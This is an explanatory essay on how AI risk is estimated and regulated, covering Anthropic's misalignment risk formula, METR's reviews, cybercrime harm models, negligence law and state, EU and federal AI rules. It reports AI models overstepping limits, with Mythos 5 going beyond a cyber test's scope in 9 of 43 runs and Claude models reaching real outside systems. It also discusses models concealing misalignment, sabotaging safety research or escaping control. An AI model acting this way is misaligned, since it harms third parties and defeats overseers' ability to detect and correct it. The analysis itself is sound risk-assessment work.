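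Amodei could be right that the odds depend on developers' choices, and Collman and colleagues could still be right about the frameworks. If good choices cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%, they matter a great deal, but the risk is still large. The two sides disagree about how low the best available choices can bring the risk, and neither gives a figure that the other could check. Amodei's view is best supported for misuse, where companies can attack their own filters and count the failures. It has less support for misalignment in models more capable than any so far, because success with weaker models may not carry over. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began after Collman and colleagues wrote, partly meet their demand for an overall assessment, but its policy still doesn't specify a probability at which the company would stop.

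The public reasons for the four main decisions leave different amounts of room for evidence to change the outcome:

| Decision | Stated reason | Method it shows | What would have changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | Case-based: each release is evidence about the next | Signs of serious misuse of a smaller version |
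| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | No strong argument left that the risk was low | Capability trigger with a precautionary burden of proof | Tests that clearly ruled the capability out |
| Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | Cyber safeguards not yet strong enough | Judgement about one model, with access in stages | Stronger safeguards, which ended the restriction |
| Delay of the next model, November 2026 | Time to protect the weights and improve alignment | Judgement about readiness, with no published trigger | Progress that satisfies Anthropic by January |

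## How much of a published AI risk calculation rests on past cases?

In the summer of 2026, two groups published formulas for AI risk. Anthropic's August Risk Report breaks the danger from misaligned models into factors, and a team of researchers tried to estimate the cost of the extra cybercrime that a more capable model could lead to. Both formulas come from decision theory, but people still have to measure each input, judge it, or carry it over from earlier cases they consider similar enough. Many inputs combine these methods, such as a test result measured on a practice network and then applied to real ones.

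### Anthropic's formula for misalignment

Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's most capable models at that point were Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2. The company wants to know how much catastrophic harm to expect if such models misuse their access to an organisation's systems or decisions. It considers eight ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or tampering with the data that will train its successors.

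Anthropic splits the expected harm into three parts. Known misalignment is behaviour it has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment is severe, and would affect what a model does across a wide range of situations, but Anthropic hasn't noticed it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment is also severe and unnoticed, but only particular situations bring it out. The expected harm from each part is

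probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm left unmitigated

The total is the sum of the three parts, plus allowances for pathways Anthropic didn't think of and for deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic considers both allowances low.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists and would cause 0.001 catastrophes a year, but safeguards stop 80% of the harm. It then contributes 1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 catastrophes a year. Suppose also that unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and would cause 0.5 catastrophes a year, but safeguards stop 60% of the harm. It contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 catastrophes a year, ten times as much, even though it probably doesn't exist.

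In place of numbers, Anthropic uses words:

| Part | Probability | Harm | Share left unmitigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, in one rating with harm | Low, in one rating with probability | Low |

Nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" without first choosing a number for each. One reader might choose 0.1% and 20%, for a product of 0.02%. Another might choose 2% and 40%, for a product of 0.8%, which is forty times as high. Both readings seem fair, and both readers would still have to estimate how much harm the misalignment would do.

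Anthropic may reasonably think that numbers would seem more reliable than they are. The formula is still useful without numbers because it shows where the argument is weakest. Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, so its case depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

### The precedent behind "very low"

Anthropic gives four reasons for that rating, and grades each one:

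| Reason | Severe pervasive misalignment is... | Kind of input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Carried over from past cases |
| Experiments that trained models to misbehave | Somewhat unlikely | Measured, then carried over to ordinary training |
| The processes that trained the new models | Somewhat unlikely | Judged |
| Alignment tests of the new models | Unlikely | Measured, then judged |

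The first reason is that Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier, less capable models, which it trained in similar ways, so it infers that the new models probably have none either. Its February report had already given experience with prior models as one reason to expect Claude Opus 4.6 to be safe. The precedent then was Opus 4.5, which Anthropic considered "sufficiently similar" in training and capabilities.

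METR doubted the likeness in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, written in March 2026. Its evaluators thought the changes in scale and training between the two models, some of which Anthropic had described to them privately, might well be large enough that the behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. METR still classed the issue as minor, and agreed that a model trained under Anthropic's practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals.

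This kind of precedent also tends to weaken as the need for it grows. The new model is nearly always more capable than the ones that behaved well, so Anthropic can't argue that what held for them holds even more strongly for the new one. It has to argue that the extra capability makes no relevant difference.

The second reason combines a measurement with an analogy. Researchers deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and the resulting misbehaviour was fairly obvious. By analogy, this suggests that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour in a model that became misaligned by accident. Anthropic has been less confident in this analogy since one of the summer's hacking incidents.

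Anthropic combines grades of "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" into an overall "very unlikely". Four moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one, provided they don't all fail together. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are severely misaligned, and the four kinds of evidence would look reassuring for a misaligned model 20%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, all four look reassuring for only 1%, or 2, of the misaligned models. If all four also look reassuring for each of the 800 other models, a model with four good results has a 2 in 802 chance of being severely misaligned, or about 0.25%.

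Now suppose there is a 5% chance that misaligned models can conceal their misalignment, in which case all the evidence looks reassuring. About 12 of the 200 misaligned models then pass, and the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises to 12 in 812, or about 1.5%. More evidence of the same kind can't bring that chance below about 1.2%.

Anthropic's case does have such a shared assumption. The first claim in its August argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and if that claim is wrong, the clean record of earlier models is much weaker evidence. In March, METR recorded itself as "uncertain" about the corresponding claim for Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic's other three main claims.

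METR also complained that Anthropic had never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion. If a model cheats on a task, Anthropic can treat this as a sign of a more serious problem or as a minor fault of a familiar kind without contradicting anything it wrote beforehand. A court has similar freedom when it decides how to describe a precedent.

### What new cases did to the rating

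Between February and August, Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, the change came partly from greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". New cases therefore changed the formula's output, as they should. But without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

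One of the most informative cases came too late for Anthropic's Risk Report. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on its cyber tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters that normally limit the model's cyber abilities were off. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report ten days after the institute's report, and it published its own assessment on 23 October.

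Nine in 43, or 21%, is a measured frequency, which the Risk Report's formula badly needs. But it can't go straight into the probability column, because it measures how often one model overstepped in one exercise with its filters off, and Anthropic needs the chance of catastrophic harm across all the work its models do. Somebody has to judge how similar the two situations are, and in Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms the similarity could be 0.1 or 0.001. Anthropic would still have done better to make that judgement before rating the harm from known misalignment as low.

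Past cases can also be missing from the record. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

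The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR could not have known about it in March, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The January incident doesn't contradict this remark, because it happened in testing, but it shows that a lack of known incidents sometimes means only that nobody has found one yet.

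METR was probably right to treat a few weeks without a visible major incident as some evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause an incident that quickly. Suppose 20 in 1,000 models are dangerous. If 30% of the dangerous ones would cause a visible major incident within weeks, 14 dangerous models remain among the 994 that cause none, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 2% to 1.4%. If 90% would, the chance falls to 0.2%. Quiet weeks are better evidence against clumsy misbehaviour than against harm that builds up slowly, such as bad safety research, whose effects might take years to appear.

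### METR agrees, for a different reason

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the "low" risk rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

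The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had a great deal of other non-public data for a later review of the section on automated research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR reach the same verdict on the same models for different reasons, which Sunstein, writing about courts, calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The difference matters only when the next model arrives. If the risk is low because Anthropic knows how to train well-behaved models, there is reason to expect its next model to be fairly safe too. But if the risk is low because current models can't do enough damage, their good record is little evidence about a model that can. METR's reason is largely about harm, the factor Anthropic left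 unrated for unknown pervasive misalignment.

The disagreement also makes a clean record ambiguous, because a model with no tendency to cause harm and a model not capable enough to cause it would leave the same record. Anthropic could help separate the two explanations by predicting which long tasks its next model will and won't manage. METR had already complained in March about the lack of such falsifiable predictions. The main evidence for the limits on Opus 4.6's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

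### A price for added cybercrime

Cybercrime is a much easier subject for a formula, because it happens constantly and people have counted some of the losses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a common unit for comparing the vague cyber thresholds of different AI companies, and chose expected harm in dollars. For each type of attack, they calculate

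expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI help and once for a world with it. The difference, summed over all types of attack, is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts of some kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $225 million, an increase of $125 million. The increase in attempts alone would have added $50 million, and so would the increase in the success rate alone. The other $25 million arises because the two changes multiply.

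An attack usually has several stages, and its probability of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. This makes the result sensitive to small errors in the estimate for each stage. With five stages and an 80% chance at each, about 33% of attempts succeed. If the chance at each stage is really 90%, about 59% succeed.

The last step multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service and below 1 for restricted access, and it can be above 1 for published weights. In the example, a factor of 0.1 for access limited to vetted customers would make the added harm $12.5 million, and a factor of 3 for published weights would make it $375 million.

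### Where the dollars come from

The model is anchored to an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced this estimate in early 2026. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on security spending, scaling the two surveys up to the whole world. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting only $16.6 billion in losses, but Anterola and colleagues treat this total as a lower limit because most victims don't report.

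The other inputs have less behind them:

| Input | Basis | Kind of input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly harm without AI | Victim surveys and security spending | Measured in two countries, then extrapolated |
| Harm per successful attack | Companies' past costs from data breaches | Carried over from past cases |
| AI's ability to carry out attacks | Tests on a simulated 32-step company network | Measured, then carried over to real networks |
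| Extra attempts, and chances of success | The researchers' own estimates | Judged |
| Effect of restricting access | The researchers' own estimates | Judged |

Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as priors that they chose themselves "for illustration". They also warn that the tests on the simulated network don't directly estimate how often real criminals would succeed. A real company has defenders who respond and equipment that nobody documented, so the researchers still have to judge how similar the two kinds of network are, even if they express that judgement as a probability.

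The calculation implies that keeping the added harm below $1 billion requires cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The added harm under public access is therefore about $67 billion in the model ($1 billion divided by 0.015).

The $1 billion comes from California and New York laws, which refer to damage from an incident rather than a yearly total, so the comparison is loose. The 1.5% is also not a share of users, because a company could admit only 1% of customers and still exceed the limit if it admitted the wrong ones.

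The uncertainty in the $500 billion anchor alone changes the answer considerably. If the added harm rises in proportion to the harm without AI, exposure could be as high as 7.5% at the bottom of the anchor's confidence interval, but would have to be as low as 0.75% at the top. The researchers hold the harm per successful attack fixed, which may make their estimate too low. They also assume that AI raises the success rate of several kinds of attack, and if it doesn't, their estimate is too high.

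Public access would exceed the $1 billion limit even if the $67 billion estimate were ten times too high. But several of the inputs are guesses, and the calculation multiplies them together. If three of them were each four times too high, the estimate would be 64 times too high and the true figure would be about $1 billion.

A company that wants to know whether its vetting programme is good enough gets even less help. It needs to know whether the programme brings exposure down to 1%, 2% or 10%, but Anterola and colleagues consider the effect of release conditions the least well supported part of their model. They can offer only a target, and the company would have to measure its own programme against it.

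### No number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, where the arithmetic is no harder, but found too little evidence to defend a minimum threshold. They produced a list of the missing evidence instead of a number.

Part of the difference surely comes from the record of past cases. Fraud and break-ins happen often enough for surveys to count them, but serious biological attacks are so rare that there is little data on the number of attempts, the success rate or the typical harm. A formula can still give weight to an attack that has never happened, but someone has to judge how much, and with so few cases a bad judgement is hard to correct.

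For AI that automates AI research, the researchers gave up on estimating expected harm. They measure the pace of AI progress, establish the past trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This method covers the wording that all three companies they studied use, but it makes past cases the standard of comparison, and a trend doesn't show how much faster progress would be too fast.

### Should such estimates decide a release?

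In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised using risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds. In the cyber example, a company that accepts up to $1 billion of added harm would look for the score on a test network that corresponds to that much harm.

The estimate behind the score could still be wrong, and a tenfold error would put the threshold in the wrong place. But the company has to make this difficult estimate only once, preferably before it knows which model will come close to the threshold.

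Other industries more often compare risk estimates directly with a limit. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. US nuclear regulators are an exception, since they use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues would also let AI companies use estimates directly, but only as one consideration among several, with more weight as the estimates become more reliable.

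Koessler and colleagues' argument for having a risk limit at all doesn't depend on great accuracy. A limit can help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and it avoids committing to particular safety measures too early. But somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when the risk estimate is vague. Those are value judgements that more data won't settle, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make them.

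Quantitative methods have improved since 2024. Anterola and colleagues build on a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, which starts by defining a scenario and ends with an estimate of expected harm. An important step is to choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and map them to quantities in the risk model, so that others can check how a new test result changes the estimate. Yet Anterola and colleagues use their calculation to inform capability thresholds and write that it does not determine release decisions, so the 2024 advice still holds on this point.

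Anterola and colleagues ignore correlations between the stages of an attack and don't adjust the chance of success at each stage for the attacker's skill. Bayesian networks could fix this weakness in such models. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and their causes, with a table for each event that gives the event's probability under every combination of its causes. It can include skill as a cause of success at every stage.

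Suppose half of all attackers are experts, who have an 80% chance of getting through each of two stages, and half are novices, who have a 10% chance. Experts succeed at both stages 64% of the time and novices 1%, so 32.5% of all attacks succeed. Multiplying the average chance at each stage, 45%, gives only about 20%. That figure is too low because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably an expert, and so is likely to get through the second.

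The network corrects the arithmetic but needs more inputs, such as the mix of expert and novice attackers. If only a fifth of attackers are experts, the correct figure is 13.6%, so a mistake about the mix could affect the figure more than the correlation did. Specialists could estimate the mix, or investigators could infer it from past attacks, though their records would omit attackers who escaped notice. AI help might also make some novices nearly as capable as experts, and the old mix would then be a poor guide to the new one.

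Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their model would replace their own priors with structured expert estimates, records of past incidents, results from test networks, and audited measurements of how well safeguards work. The audits would probably help most with release decisions, because the effect of restricting access is the part of the present model with the least evidence.

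## How do governments decide what AI risk is acceptable?

So far regulators have not set a numerical limit on acceptable AI risk. None of the main American or European rules for frontier models limits the probability of a catastrophe, and most let the developer decide first whether a model's risk is acceptable. If the model then does serious harm, the final decision may fall to a court, which would ask whether the developer was negligent. Judges have long decided negligence cases about other technologies by using past cases and cost-benefit reasoning together.

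### Two tugs and a barge

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds, but the crews missed it because the only radios on board were the masters' own, and neither worked.

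The tugs' owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply radios either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, held the tugs liable anyway (Hand, 1932). He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that common practice is no excuse. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses it to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because American courts look for reasonable practice, not just common practice. But Hand's ruling is narrower than the rule. He found "no custom at all" about radios, since one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. His remark that some precautions are necessary even if everybody neglects them was therefore arguably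 *obiter dictum*, which doesn't bind later courts. He did rule that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court may find that they were right and the others too slack. That would help someone suing an AI company whose rivals had better safeguards.

Hand reasoned partly from cases. The masters of other tows had heard a milder forecast that morning and taken shelter, partly because they saw one another do it. Hand thought this was unusually good evidence of what a prudent master would do. He also weighed costs and benefits, noting that a radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection.

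Fifteen years later he turned the weighing into a formula. A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

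B < P × L

Suppose an AI company could spend $2 million on keeping its agents away from outside systems during tests. Without this precaution, there is a 1% chance that an agent will break into a company's network and do $500 million of damage. With it, the chance is 0.2%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $4 million (0.8% of $500 million), which is more than it costs, so the company is obliged to take it. A further $3 million precaution that removes the remaining 0.2% chance would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so the company isn't obliged to take that one.

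Hand put no numbers into his formula. He wrote that there could be "no general rule" about when an attendant must be on board. He held only that this owner should have had one aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly shifting barges. He left open whether an attendant was also needed at night and suggested that custom might settle it.

The formula was still useful because it showed which facts were relevant. A coming storm matters because it raises P, and a crowded harbour matters because a loose barge will hit more things. This partly answers Arras, who doubted that people could pick out the relevant features of a case without some theory.

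### When nobody knows P

Hand observed that every vessel breaks from its moorings now and then, so a judge in a port city could form a reasonable estimate of P. For a frontier model, P may be close to a guess. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss. The developer has a duty to adopt it if the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the developer's expert puts the chance at 0.1% and the injured party's expert puts it at 10%, the expected loss is either $1 million or $100 million. The formula narrows the dispute to the value of P but doesn't show the jury how to estimate it. The jury will also know that the accident happened, which may lead it to think P was high all along.

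Even if everyone agrees on P, liability deters the largest harms too little, because a company can't pay more than it has and a bad enough catastrophe may leave nobody to sue. If a company worth $50 billion takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm to society is $100 million, but the expected cost to the company is at most $5 million. A $20 million safeguard would then lose money for its shareholders, although omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula.

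### A definition that looks like a limit

These problems give legislators a reason to act before harm occurs. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

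SB 53 sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and it doesn't forbid a company to release a model that might cause one. The definition determines which risks developers have to write about. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer may set those thresholds by calculating expected harm or by comparing the model with earlier ones.

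The definition excludes information that people could already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's AI model already gives the same instructions. This partly prevents the baseline from drifting upward as each model is judged against the last one.

However, the definition requires a "single incident", so it excludes a million small frauds that together cost $60 billion. Its cyberattack clause also excludes hacking that a human closely directs. Much of the added cybercrime whose cost Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate would probably fall outside the definition.

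Legislators seem to have arrived at the figure of 50 people more by redrafting and copying than by calculation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. New York's original law set it at 100 or more, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. New York then adopted California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and Illinois used the same wording. Copying helps companies by giving them one definition to work with, but it also means that the three states' agreement on 50 is hardly better evidence for that figure than one state's choice would be.

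### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule in the 2025 version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That wording is close to the language of negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

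Her complaint has some merit, because courts may need decades of cases to settle the meaning of a word like "unreasonable". But the amended law doesn't supply the missing detail either. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and requires each large developer to publish its own thresholds, as California does. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so the department may later narrow developers' choices. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

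Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, gave the precautionary reason that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

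The audits start in 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report on whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act, which mostly means whether it has published a framework and followed it. Suppose one company allows its model to answer 1 in 20 dangerous questions and the model answers 1 in 25, while another company allows 1 in 1,000 and its model answers 1 in 800. The first company has met its own standard and the second has not, although the second company's model is 32 times less likely to answer. An audit like this can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

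The EU comes closer to asking for an explicit decision rule. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) and to applying them when deciding whether to proceed. They have to justify their criteria, which will usually be measurable tiers of capability, and leave a safety margin. They may also use estimates of risk, so a signatory could adopt a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't have to.

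This goes further than the American state laws, because a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has committed not to proceed. The code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company with very lax criteria might have to defend them to the Commission. If the Commission explained its decisions, they could become something like precedents for other companies.

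### Washington's accord and three bills

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation, and that the vice president praised this approach on 29 September 2026. The accord the White House presented that day is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord.

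On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). So the companies will choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors will apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the auditors. That is a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

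Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who decides first:

| Instrument | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | What the decision rests on |
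| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | The developer | Its own published thresholds, with litigation if harm follows |
| EU code of practice | The provider, subject to action by the European Commission | Its own criteria for acceptable risk |
| White House accord | The company | Internal controls and board oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | A regulator's case-by-case judgement, without binding federal safety standards |
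| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator, before an advanced model's release | Case-by-case approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, with government evaluators inside the company and a regulator who can block the model | Case-by-case judgement, and litigation over unintended harm |

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have to decide what makes a model safe enough, and nobody has proposed a formula for this. The first few approvals would probably matter a great deal, because later applicants would argue that their models were no worse than one already approved. Relying on earlier approvals would make the agency more predictable, but an early mistake could spread to many later approvals. The agency could reduce this danger by recording its reasons for each decision, because it could then reject the comparison when a new model lacked the features that had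 justified the earlier approval.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this means strict liability, a developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, so a court would not need to estimate the probability of harm. The developer, which knows the model best, would have to estimate it instead, because it would save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the expected damages it avoids. Strict liability does nothing about damage beyond what the developer can pay, so it works better for harms such as the hacking of one business than for a pandemic.

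### Nuclear power, medicines and aircraft

People who want AI regulated often start from an industry that already is. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported creating an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A month earlier the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had recommended to a US Senate subcommittee a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) review of new medicines. Both proposals use case-based reasoning about institutions, and the choice of comparison largely determines who has to prove what. A drug maker has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, whereas a maker of ordinary software can usually sell it until somebody shows that it does harm.

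Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel, because in both industries an accident could do more damage than the companies could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that it doesn't limit the harm itself. They suggest offering AI companies a similar cap to encourage them to adopt strict safety standards. A company would accept federal certification partly to avoid unlimited lawsuits. This could be a good bargain if the certification is demanding, but otherwise the cap only widens the gap between the company's losses and society's.

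AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison because power plant technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make a risk calculation obsolete within months. It suggests borrowing from finance for fast-moving risks, from cybersecurity for risks with an adversary, and from environmental regulation for harm to outsiders. Rapid change is a stronger objection to numerical risk limits, which need probabilities that stay valid for a while, than to inspection and security rules. Kierans and colleagues concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident.

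They also draw a warning from research on the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance procedures. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework could miss the same kind of overlooking.

The comparison with medicines supports approval before release. The FDA weighs benefits against harms for a stated use, so it may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. But a frontier model has thousands of uses, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt never chose to use the model. Trials also work best for fairly common harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients will have it. To rule out a 1 in a million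 chance of an accident per use with the same confidence, a regulator would need about 3 million representative uses without an accident, and those uses are unlikely to include terrorists' attempts to misuse the model.

Aviation has a long record to draw on. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. Investigators also publish detailed crash reports, which engineers elsewhere can compare with their own designs. State AI laws provide only part of this system. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, but the states' yearly reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Developers who read them may learn how many incidents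 there were, but will find it hard to judge whether their own model is like the one that failed.

### What the veto of SB 1047 turned on

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. In effect, it would have applied a negligence standard before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

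In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The objection about settings depends on an unstated analogy between AI models and general-purpose tools. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the bill, stated it explicitly, comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If a model is like a motor, it makes sense to regulate the people who build the bomb, whereas if it is more like a stock of dangerous pathogens, it makes sense to regulate whoever holds it, whatever they intend to do with it. Under Newsom's analogy,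 the setting matters much more than the model's capabilities, which is the point he and the bill's supporters disagreed about.

Newsom's point about small models is a weaker cost-benefit claim than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large and small models each cause $500 million of expected harm a year, and that a law covering only large ones would prevent $300 million of it at a cost of $200 million. The law's net benefit is $100 million. The harm from small models doesn't change that, though it is a reason to extend the law. The law would do more harm than good only if people became so careless about small models that the harm from them rose by more than $100 million, or 20%. Newsom's argument therefore depended on the law creating a false sense of security, and he gave no estimate of how large that effect would be. He could have argued from the cost to innovation instead, but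 he gave no figure for that either.

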